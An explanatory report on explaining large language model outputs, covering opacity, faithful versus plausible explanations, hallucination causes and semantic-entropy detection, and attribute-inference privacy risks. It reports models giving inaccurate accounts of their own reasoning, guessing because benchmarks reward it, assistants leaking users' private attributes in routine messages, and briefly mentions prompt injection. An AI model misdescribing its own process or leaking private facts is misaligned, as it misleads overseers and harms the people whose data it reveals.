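# Explaining the outputs of large language models: methods, audits and trust

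## What opacity, explanation and audit mean

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text should come next. Companies and public bodies use such models to answer questions, summarise records and advise on decisions. A model is opaque when an observer cannot tell why it produced an output, and large language models are usually opaque both to the people who use them and to the people who built them. An explanation is a claim about what caused an output. An audit is a systematic check of an AI system against a stated claim or standard, using evidence that other people can review.

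In an invented example, a hospital runs an assistant that uses a language model. The assistant reads a patient's file, which includes age, symptoms, test results and a note by an earlier doctor. A search tool adds passages from a clinical guideline. The assistant then recommends for or against referral to a specialist and gives a few sentences of reasons. For one patient it recommends against referral, and the clinician wants to know why.

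### From context to answer

The model's context is everything it receives when it answers. Here, that is the hospital's instructions, the patient file, the guideline passages and the clinician's question. Software first cuts the context into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model then transforms these lists in many layers. Its weights, which are numbers fixed by training, determine each transformation. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which change with every text.

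Most current language models use a design with the name Transformer, in which tokens exchange information through an operation called attention. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give the standard formula:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)V$$

The model multiplies the token lists by three tables of weights to obtain the queries Q, the keys K and the values V. Multiplying Q by K turned on its side gives a score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by the square root of the query length, d_q, keeps the scores in a moderate range, and the softmax function turns each row of scores into positive shares that add to one. Each row of Z is a mixture of the tokens' values, weighted by those shares. This lets the word "referral" in the clinician's question take up information from a blood result several pages earlier.

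After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the context and runs the model again to get the next one. Suppose that after the words "Referral is" the model gives "not" a probability of 0.6 and "advisable" a probability of 0.3. Given the same file, most runs would then produce advice against referral, and a sizeable minority would produce advice in favour. An operator can make the answers more repeatable by setting the software to take the most probable token every time, but this doesn't make them easier to explain.

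Nobody wrote a rule on referrals into this procedure. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), models learn their own strategies during training, and those strategies are encoded in the billions of computations a model performs for each word. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledged there that it did not understand how models do most of what they do.

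Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, set such a model beside a rule that staff can read. In their scenario an urgent-care clinic scores patients with chest pain to decide who sees a cardiologist the same day:

$$s = 1.0\,(\text{ECG abnormal}) + 1.0\,(\text{troponin elevated}) + 0.5\,(\text{age over 65}) - 1.0\,(\text{clear non-cardiac cause})$$

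Each term in brackets is 0 or 1, and a score of 2 or more puts the patient on the fast track. A patient over 65 with an abnormal heart tracing (ECG) scores 1.5 while the test for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is pending. An elevated result raises the score to 2.5 and moves the patient to the fast track. A nurse can state the reason for the decision in one sentence, and a physician can check it.

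The clinic later adds a chat assistant. The physician asks it what would happen if only the troponin result changed, and it replies that this depends on the overall picture. The scenario is a scripted illustration, so it gives no evidence of how often real assistants answer this way, but it does show that staff lack a formula for predicting the assistant's answers. They could change the troponin entry and run the assistant again, but they would learn only how it behaved on that file, not what to expect on the next one. Pafla and colleagues criticize open-ended chat that gives users no stable factors to inspect and change. They do not conclude that linear scores are good and language models bad.

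### Where opacity comes from

Burrell's *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* distinguishes three kinds of opacity, which result from corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics and scale of machine learning itself. All three can occur in one hospital. The clinician may not know how language models work, the vendor may withhold details of its product, and the vendor's engineers, who have both the knowledge and the details, still have billions of weights to interpret.

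Explanation methods mainly address the opacity that comes from a model's complexity. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats this complexity as intrinsic to the mathematics of large models, so full documentation would not remove it. Explanation methods reduce it only partly. They replace the model with something simpler, such as a ranking of influential words or a diagram of a few internal components, and this substitute leaves out interactions between factors. Pafla and colleagues add that the substitute's concepts may come from its builder rather than from the model.

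Disclosure can reduce the opacity that comes from commercial secrecy, if a company chooses it or a legislator requires it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from a university centre that studies large AI models, scores 13 developers on 100 indicators. The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, although part of the fall may be due to the index team making several indicators stricter that year. Amazon, Google, OpenAI, xAI and two other companies earned no points for basic information about their models, including size and architecture. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper behind the scores, found that companies which prepared their own reports and engaged more with the index team scored considerably higher. Developers that publish their models' weights can still score low, as DeepSeek did with 32 and Alibaba with 26. Explanation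 methods cannot supply information that a developer withholds, and some cannot run without access to the weights.

The observer's lack of expertise is partly a problem of teaching and partly a problem of how people present explanations. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses a survey in which 28% of respondents correctly said that a chatbot guesses the next words from learned patterns, while 45% thought it looked up the exact answer in a database. Only 27% of regular users answered correctly, so familiarity with the tools had not corrected the mistake. A clinician who thinks the assistant searches a database would misread even a good explanation, because she would assume it found its answer in the cited guideline passage. An explanation in language suited to the reader can narrow this gap if the simplification does not change the claim about causes.

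How the model came to have its weights can also be opaque. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates prediction opacity, which concerns why a trained model gave an output, from learning opacity, which concerns how training produced that model. It argues that learning is hard to follow because small initial differences can grow, effects feed back on their causes, and the effect of any one factor depends on the rest. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, follows the philosopher Florian Boge in the more hopeful view that the opacity of training is often accidental and reducible. The two views are compatible if they concern different things. Good records can show what engineers chose, such as which data to include and which settings to use, but not how those choices led, over the course of training, to a tendency to advise against referral.

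### From feature scores to written reasons

Early explanation research dealt with expert systems, programs that applied explicit rules, and later with classifiers, which sort an input into one of a few categories. For a classifier with a handful of input features, an explanation identifies the features that pushed the model towards its label. LIME and SHAP became the standard methods. LIME imitates the classifier around a single input with a simpler, readable model, while SHAP divides the prediction among the features using a formula from game theory. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers applied both to text, for example by marking the words that raised the probability that a classifier would label an article fake news. Such explanations could reveal that a model relied on something irrelevant, as in a well-known image example where a model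 mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background. Models that write free text have neither a short list of labels nor a fixed set of features, and an answer may run to hundreds of tokens, each with its own probabilities. These models can also produce fluent explanations of their own answers on request, but Herrera points out that being able to answer in natural language is not the same as explaining the answer.

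### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked researchers to distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. The two properties are easy to confuse when an explanation consists of written reasons.

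A press account of Anthropic's research, which the forum user I Cast Fist reposted, describes how Claude adds 36 and 59 to get 95. One sequence of steps inside the model estimates that the sum is about 92, and another works out from the last digits, 6 and 9, that it must end in 5. When a user asks how it got the answer, Claude replies that it added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and it gives the correct sum, but it is not the method the model used.

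The example also shows that a faithful explanation and a correct argument are different things. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, under which an explanation can offer sound grounds for the right answer and still misdescribe the model's decision process. Herrera uses "truthful" for statements that agree with outside facts or with the source text. In the hospital, the assistant might write that the guideline advises against referral for patients with these symptoms, and the clinician could confirm this in the guideline. If the recommendation in fact came from the earlier doctor's note, which said that no referral was needed, the explanation is truthful and plausible but unfaithful, and the clinician would wrongly believe that the recommendation was independent of the earlier doctor's opinion.

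Language models tend to give explanations that are more plausible than faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes this to how developers train them, and suggests that training on human feedback may work against faithful explanation. The argument rests more on incentives than on measurement, but it is consistent with the fact that people can reward only the text they see.

For the same reason, nobody can establish that an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg note that people who understood the model would not need the explanation, and that people who do not understand it can judge only whether the explanation sounds right. Testing whether users do better with explanations than without does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when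 it is wrong. Users would learn to accept the model's answer when the highlighting looked sensible and would make better decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

A proper check must be able to prove the explanation wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls this requirement independence. It cites earlier work on methods that gave the same explanation after researchers had replaced the model's weights with random numbers, which showed that the explanation did not describe the model. An explanation that passes such a check is still not perfectly faithful, because every explanation loses information by simplifying. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or type of input. Researchers still lack an agreed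 way to measure that degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

### One output or the model in general

The clinician's question concerns one recommendation for one patient, and researchers call an answer to it a local explanation. A global explanation describes how the model behaves or works across many inputs, for instance that it tends to give test results more influence than reported symptoms. Neither can replace the other, because a general tendency may not have operated in this patient's case and a single case does not establish a tendency. Most methods explain single outputs. Palikhe and colleagues mark 19 of the 24 entries in one table as local only. Some of those 19 examine the model's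 internal activity, so looking inside a model does not by itself produce a general description of it.

People with different duties in the hospital case would ask for different things.

| Who | What they would want explained | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Why the assistant advised against referral, and what fact would have changed the advice | One output |
| Clinician | Which entries in the file and which guideline passages drove the advice, and whether a test result had any effect | One output |
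| Hospital | For which groups of patients the assistant tends to give wrong advice, and under what conditions | The model in general |
| Developer | Whether a fault came from the instructions, the search tool or the training, and what else a repair would alter | Both |
| Regulator | Whether the evidence supports what the developer and the hospital claim about the system | The model in general, with single cases as evidence |

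An explanation's form matters as well as its content. Herrera suggests that a developer may need scores for each part of the input, while an analogy may serve a patient better. An analogy is easier to follow but harder to test, so the hospital would need to know which tested finding it is based on.

### Trust, reliance and audit

Atakishiyev and colleagues define trust as users' willingness to adopt an AI system and believe its conclusions. Such trust can be misplaced, so appropriate reliance is a stricter aim. It means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A clinician who follows every recommendation trusts the assistant completely, but she relies on it appropriately only if it never errs. An explanation that raises trust without helping users spot errors makes them more likely to accept wrong outputs, and Pafla and colleagues cite studies in which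 explanations had this effect.

An audit needs a claim that could turn out to be false, such as that a hospital's AI assistant gives the same recommendation when only the patient's postcode changes. An auditor can test this by submitting pairs of files that differ only in postcode and comparing the answers. Some other claims can be tested only with access to the model's weights and activations, and a claim like "the assistant is trustworthy" is too vague to test. Many audits need no explanation, because an auditor can count wrong recommendations without knowing what caused them. But if the hospital claims that the assistant bases its advice on the clinical guideline, that is a claim about causes. The auditor then needs an explanation, and has to test whether it is faithful before counting it as evidence.

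## Why false statements are hard to diagnose from the outside

Evidence supports the claim that the opacity of language models makes their false statements harder for people to trace and correct. It does not show that opacity makes models produce more false statements, though the common claim that opacity worsens misinformation could mean either. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) lists hallucination and opacity as separate issues, each with its own surveys.

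"Hallucination" usually means a false statement that a model presents as fact. According to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a post by the University of Oxford machine learning group OATML, the word now covers almost every kind of error, and there is no reason to expect the same mechanism behind all of them.

### Four causes of the same false sentence

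Suppose the hospital's assistant writes that a 70-year-old patient may take up to 40 mg of a drug a day, when the correct limit is 20 mg. This error could have at least four causes, and the clinician could not tell from the sentence which one produced it.

| Cause | How the assistant arrives at 40 mg | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Invention where knowledge is missing | The drug is rare, nothing in the context gives a limit, and the model produces a figure typical of similar drugs | Supply a current dosing document, and let the model answer that it does not know |
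| Misreading of supplied text | The guideline passage gives 20 mg for patients over 65 and 40 mg for younger adults, and the model uses the wrong line | Set out the passage more clearly, have the model work in steps, or use a more capable model |
| Repetition of a falsehood learned in training | Many pages in the training data wrongly give 40 mg | Correct the training, or supply the right figure and test whether the model uses it |
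| Text planted in the context or prompted by a user | An old note in the file gives 40 mg, or the clinician asks, "Since the limit is 40 mg, can I raise the dose?" | Remove the false text, restrict what the search tool may retrieve, and ask neutral questions |

A model can misread text in its own prompt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the right answer is 1. Language models receive tokens instead of letters, and a model may receive this word as D/EEP/SEE/K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Additional documents would not have corrected DeepSeek-V3's error.

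False text can enter the context by accident, as the old note did, or on purpose. Chen and colleagues mention prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read.

A hospital that misidentifies the cause of a false statement will probably choose a fix that fails. If the model misread the guideline, adding a second copy won't fix the fault. If the model learned a falsehood, instructing it to abstain when unsure may not help, because it can assign the wrong figure a very high probability. If the error came from an old note, replacing the model would be expensive, and the new model would read the same note.

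*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the type of error determines which repair works. The researchers asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, factual questions, then repeated each question with up to 30 paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings, none of which added information. With ten paraphrases, 62% of the originally wrong answers became correct under at least one variant, and 36% stayed wrong under all of them. For the remaining 2%, the model never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once.

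Kim and colleagues also ran existing methods for finding and correcting errors. Seven methods that look for signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged, but 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that bring in outside knowledge did better on persistent errors, correcting about 20%. In 15% of the 91 earlier papers on hallucination that Kim and colleagues reviewed, researchers concluded that models needed external knowledge, but in most of those papers (11% of the total) they had not checked whether a simple rephrasing would remove the error.

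However, the term "recoverable" overstates how easily a user could get the right answer. The models answered the typical recoverable question correctly for only 13% to 17% of its 30 paraphrases, so a user who rephrased a question a few times would mostly see more wrong answers and would have no way to recognise a right one. Some of the recoveries may also have been lucky guesses. The models were given no documents, so the experiment provides no evidence about misreading or planted notes.

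### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, trace language models' made-up statements to two stages of development. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. They prove that this produces errors even if every sentence in that text is true.

The proof compares writing with a simpler task, which is to sort statements into valid and erroneous ones when half are of each kind. Any language model can do this sorting. It counts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above a set threshold, and as erroneous otherwise. The model's rate of false output then has a lower bound:

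$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are erroneous, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements it misclassifies as valid or erroneous. The fraction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text around the threshold, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. A model that misclassifies 10% of statements will therefore make errors in at least about 20% of its outputs, minus the two small corrections.

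Models have the most trouble telling true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. Their derivation does not depend on the Transformer design, next-word prediction, or whether anyone can interpret the model. Engineers who understood every activation would therefore still see these errors if they had trained the model in the same way.

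A model can later avoid errors of this kind by answering "I don't know". In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model to be more useful and accurate, and measure progress with benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer as either right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. For a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently in error). The table shows a model's expected score.

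| Response | Right = 1, wrong = 0 | Right = 1, wrong = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a 30% chance of being right | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 |
| Answer with a 90% chance of being right | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Under right-or-wrong marking, even a poor guess beats abstaining. With the penalty, answering pays only above 75% confidence.

This argument about what scoring rewards does not measure how many false statements the incentive has caused. A comparison in OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper, fits the argument. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost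 three times as many false answers. The two models differ in more than their willingness to abstain, and gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that training on human feedback can also lead models to hedge or refuse when a question is obscure. Whether a model guesses or holds back probably depends on what its developer rewarded, which an outside user has little way of knowing.

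The theory best explains falsehoods that a model invents. Kalai and colleagues only briefly mention errors copied from training data, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", and note that post-training reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### Semantic entropy

If a model is guessing, its guesses should vary when someone asks again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a detector. Entropy is a measure of how spread out a set of outcomes is, and "semantic" means that the method compares meanings instead of wordings. It has three steps:

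1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on, and keep every answer.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second, smaller model checks whether each of two answers implies the other. "40 mg a day" and "no more than 40 mg daily" would go into one group, and "20 mg" into another.
3. Work out the share of answers in each group, and compute the entropy of those shares.

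If p_j is the share of answers in group j, and ln is the natural logarithm, the entropy is:

$$SE = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Suppose the clinician asks for the dose limit ten times. Five answers give 40 mg, three give 20 mg and two give 60 mg. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) uses base-2 logarithms, which would give about 1.49 bits for the same answers. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum of 2.30 nats. The clinician can infer from a score of 1.03 that the model's answer is unstable, but not which figure is right, and in this case the right one is in the minority.

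If all ten answers instead say 40 mg, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 is 0. Ten correct answers of 20 mg would also score 0. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, so it cannot distinguish a fact from a falsehood that the model repeats every time. The model may have learned that falsehood, or it may be reading it from the same old note on every run.

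Farquhar and colleagues claimed to detect only a subset of hallucinations, the arbitrary and incorrect answers they call confabulations. (Kim and colleagues use the word for almost the opposite, errors that persist however one asks.) Farquhar also said, in a University of Oxford announcement (2024), that the method, semantic entropy, would not catch consistent mistakes. Some later advice is less careful. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as ready for use as a safety gate in clinical work, and treats answers that agree as more trustworthy. Such answers may be more trustworthy on average, but the gate would let through the errors a model repeats most consistently.

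### How such detectors perform in tests

Researchers usually score a detector by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. For every wrong answer from four open models, they drew 15 further samples and called the error self-consistent if all the samples meant the same as the original. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, where 0.5 is chance. Scores can fall below 0.5 because right answers vary a little from run to run, whereas self-consistent errors by definition do not.

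Across nine models with up to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between repeated answers became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. Different models seldom shared these self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Asking a model from another developer may therefore expose errors that repeating the question to the same model would miss.

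Li and colleagues used a stricter criterion and found a smaller blind spot. About 12% of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's hallucinations on a reading-comprehension dataset were identical in all ten sampled answers. Across three models and three datasets, semantic entropy scored between 0.66 and 0.78. They then trained the models to vary their wording, which made meanings diverge mainly when the model was wrong, and the best score rose to 0.84. Only someone who can retrain the model can use this remedy. *BEACON* (2026) reports a score of only 0.60 for semantic entropy, but it uses its own benchmark and argues for a competing detector.

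False statements are even harder to diagnose in long answers, because once a model has written one false claim, that claim becomes part of the context and later sentences build on it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in the run. These follow-on claims were almost four times as common as the first ones. The work is a preprint by one author at a company, and this test used only open models with at most 8 billion weights, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, a detector based on semantic entropy would flag the first false sentence of a referral letter and then give weaker warnings about the false sentences that follow.

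When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that allowed the model to answer "I don't know", persistent errors fell from 36% to 4% of all wrong answers, because in most of these cases the model now expressed uncertainty at least once. However, the seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the persistent errors that remained. Methods that use a model's internal activity did better on persistent errors than methods that use only its text.

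### Rates of false statements in medicine and law

No single error rate applies to language models, because the rate depends on the questions, the model and how often it abstains. Badhe and colleagues cite a study, MIMIC-RD, in which open models failed to predict about 60% of patients' rare diseases even though the prompt described the relevant signs. This figure measures missed diagnoses rather than false statements, since a model can miss a disease without stating anything false, or name the right disease and still invent a reference. For law, Badhe and colleagues give no rate, but they say models can do well on bar exam questions and still frequently invent answers about local statutes, lower courts' procedural rules and seldom-cited cases.

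These results don't give a current rate of false statements for either field, because the SimpleQA results come from 2025 and from general questions, and most of the detector tests used small open models that are weaker than current commercial ones. A hospital that needs a figure for its own assistant has to measure it, using questions its staff ask and including rare conditions, where errors are likely to be more common. It should report wrong answers and abstentions separately, since accuracy alone would have hidden the difference between OpenAI's two models.

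### Checking a claim without explaining the model

A good objection to tying misinformation to opacity at all is that people can check a claim without an explanation of the model. A clinician who doubts the 40 mg limit can look it up in a dosing reference. Even a faithful explanation would not show whether 40 mg is correct, and a merely plausible one might discourage her from checking.

A theoretical result also supports using outside evidence. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that an automated detector cannot identify hallucinations if it learns only from correct examples, but can once experts also supply labelled errors. The detector needs information about which statements are false, and people can supply it without knowing how the model works.

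The objection holds for detection wherever a reference exists and someone has time to consult it. It is weaker for a recommendation against referral, which no reference book can confirm for a particular patient. It does not cover diagnosis (finding the cause of an error) or repair (stopping the error from recurring). Looking up the dose protects one patient, but the hospital still has to decide whether to edit the file, change the search tool, reword its instructions or ask the vendor for a different model. A detector's score gives little guidance on that choice. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that high semantic entropy signals uncertainty but does not show whether the cause is missing knowledge, information going astray inside the model or poorly calibrated confidence.

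Staff can diagnose some false statements from outside. They can delete the old note and run the assistant again several times. If the answers change to 20 mg, the note was probably the cause. If the guideline passage was in the context and the assistant gets the limit right when given only that passage, misreading is the likely explanation. These tests don't require access to the weights, but they do require the full context, so staff can't run them properly if the vendor withholds its instructions or the retrieved passages.

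If the assistant still answers 40 mg when the file is empty and the question is neutral, the error comes from its training, but its answers alone may not show whether it learned a falsehood or invented a figure. Varying answers suggest invention, but uniform answers are ambiguous because a model can also invent the same figure every time. Tan and colleagues suggest that consistent errors may come from misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced in later training, and leave the question open. An investigator would need access to the training data or the model's internal activity to find out more, and most hospitals have neither.

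## How models infer private facts about people

A language model can infer something about a person without stating it in its answer, which makes the inference harder to check than a visible error such as a false dose limit. Suppose a patient tells the hospital's assistant that she needs an appointment after her night shift and has to take two buses. The model may infer that she has a low income and suggest a cheaper treatment. She can't tell what it inferred, whether the inference was right, or whether it changed the answer, so she has no reason to object.

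### Memorisation and inference

A model that has memorised personal data from its training text can repeat it, for example a phone number from a web page. A model can also deduce an undisclosed fact about a person, such as their location or health, from text in its prompt. This is called attribute inference, and it doesn't require the fact to be in the training data. Removing a person's data from the training set can prevent the model from repeating it, but the model can still infer facts about them from new text.

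Researchers have studied memorisation far more than inference. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, used GPT-4.1 to sort 1,322 papers on AI privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Only 5.8% dealt with indirect attribute inference, while 48.4% dealt with leaks of training data. The 5.8% includes work on numerical representations of text that predates current language models. The split also depends on definitions, because the scheme counts some research called "attribute inference attack" as training-data leakage.

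Mireshghallah and Li disagree with Chen and Shokri (2026) more about how much memorisation matters than about inference. Mireshghallah and Li consider word-for-word repetition of pretraining text an overrated threat, but they take memorisation more seriously when a developer trains a model further on a small dataset, such as a hospital's own records. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri argue that tests for exact repetition miss most partly memorised text.

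### The inference task

Let t be a text written by person u, and let y be the true value of one attribute, such as u's city. An attacker puts instructions before and after the text and gives the result to an ordinary model M, which returns a guess ŷ:

$$\hat{y} = M(\text{prefix} \oplus t \oplus \text{suffix})$$

The symbol ⊕ means joining pieces of text. Over N such cases, accuracy is the share of guesses that match the truth:

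$$\mathrm{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

The term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Some tests measure top-3 accuracy, which allows three guesses and counts a success if any is right. The attacker doesn't have to train anything and can use the same instructions for every person.

Models can infer private facts from slight clues. One commuter complained online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a post that mentions the Industrial Area roundabout and watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. The roundabout points to Doha, and someone of secondary-school age in 2010 would now be about 28 to 33.

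### How well models infer attributes

The Melbourne example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first broad test of this ability. The researchers sampled 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments in total and labelled eight attributes by hand: age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. The labellers could see which forum each comment came from and search the web for the hardest cases, while the models received only the comments.

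Staab and colleagues tested how well nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, could infer private facts about people. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time. The researchers estimated that models did this at a hundredth of the cost and in 1/240 of the time that people needed, which would cut about 112 hours of labelling to roughly half an hour. When they checked whether the models had memorised the comments, they found only a few common links and quotations.

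The 85% measures agreement with the researchers' labels, which the Reddit users never confirmed. It also covers only attributes that a person had managed to infer, so it isn't the chance of a correct guess about a randomly chosen user. About a quarter of the labels concerned sex, which a random guess gets right half the time. These limits affect the cost comparison less, and it may matter more, because a human investigator has to choose a target, while a model is cheap enough to run on everyone on a forum.

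Later scores are lower, but they were measured on different material. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on synthetic comments. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 65% on a dataset called PersonalReddit. Staab and colleagues' dataset has the same name, but they withheld its real profiles and released 525 synthetic examples instead, so the shared name doesn't make the two results comparable. These scores don't establish whether newer models are better or worse at inference.

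Models can also use photographs as clues. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) reports that six models that process images and text were clearly faster and more accurate than human participants. A Qwen model and GPT-4o graded the answers, and models from both families were among the six tested, so the grading may have favoured those models.

The wording of the prompt also affects what a model infers. *GraphProfiler* (2026) includes a comparison prompt that instructs the model not to guess from stereotypes and allows it to answer "Unknown". A test that forces a guess rewards a model for making something up about a person, as right-or-wrong marking does with factual questions.

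### Assistants that reveal facts held in memory

In the tests above, someone deliberately set out to profile a person, but an assistant can also reveal a private fact while doing an ordinary errand. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that remember details about their user and write to other people on the user's behalf (*InferPriv*). If an assistant books a hotel and asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, the travel coordinator can guess that the user has diabetes.

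The benchmark has 950 cases built from 10 invented people, 10 sensitive attributes and 10 routine tasks, such as arranging a flight or a dinner. Each person has 27 harmless memory entries, to which the researchers added three records that indicate one attribute. They scored only combinations in which the assistant could complete the task without those records. The assistant wrote five replies per case, and a separate model, which saw none of the memory, made at most three guesses about the sender's private attributes.

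Because such a guess can be right by luck, Huang and colleagues repeated every case without the three sensitive records. They subtracted the rate of correct guesses in this control run from the rate in the main run to measure the leakage that the sensitive records caused. The table shows how often at least one of the five replies named the attribute, and the corrected rate at which the guessing model inferred it. The privacy prompt told the assistant not to overshare and to include only what the recipient needed.

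| Model | Named, ordinary prompt | Inferable, ordinary prompt | Named, privacy prompt | Inferable, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Under the privacy prompt, a search for the word "diabetes" in outgoing messages would therefore have flagged neither GPT-6.1-Sol nor Gemini-3.8-Flash, although their replies still revealed the attribute in a quarter and a sixth of cases, respectively. Having GPT-6.1-Sol reason for longer made little difference. Removing the name of the condition from the memory also made little difference, because the remaining details, such as insulin supplies, still shaped the replies.

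These percentages describe the worst of five replies, so the rate for a single message would be lower. The guessing model also had instructions to look for private attributes, which most hotel staff would not do. The comparison between named and inferable attributes is more reliable than the exact rates. The assistants were also revealing more than their tasks required, since they met all the necessary constraints in over 90% of cases under the privacy prompt.

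### What people expect and accept

People are poor at predicting what a model can work out from their words. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 adults in the United States short synthetic texts, each revealing one of eight attributes, and asked them to rate how likely a model was to infer each attribute. Participants recognised the revealed attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location and relationship status and worst on occupation, and only 8% got all four of their texts right. Frequent chatbot users did no better than others. Participants knew the study was about privacy, so people who aren't thinking about privacy may do worse.

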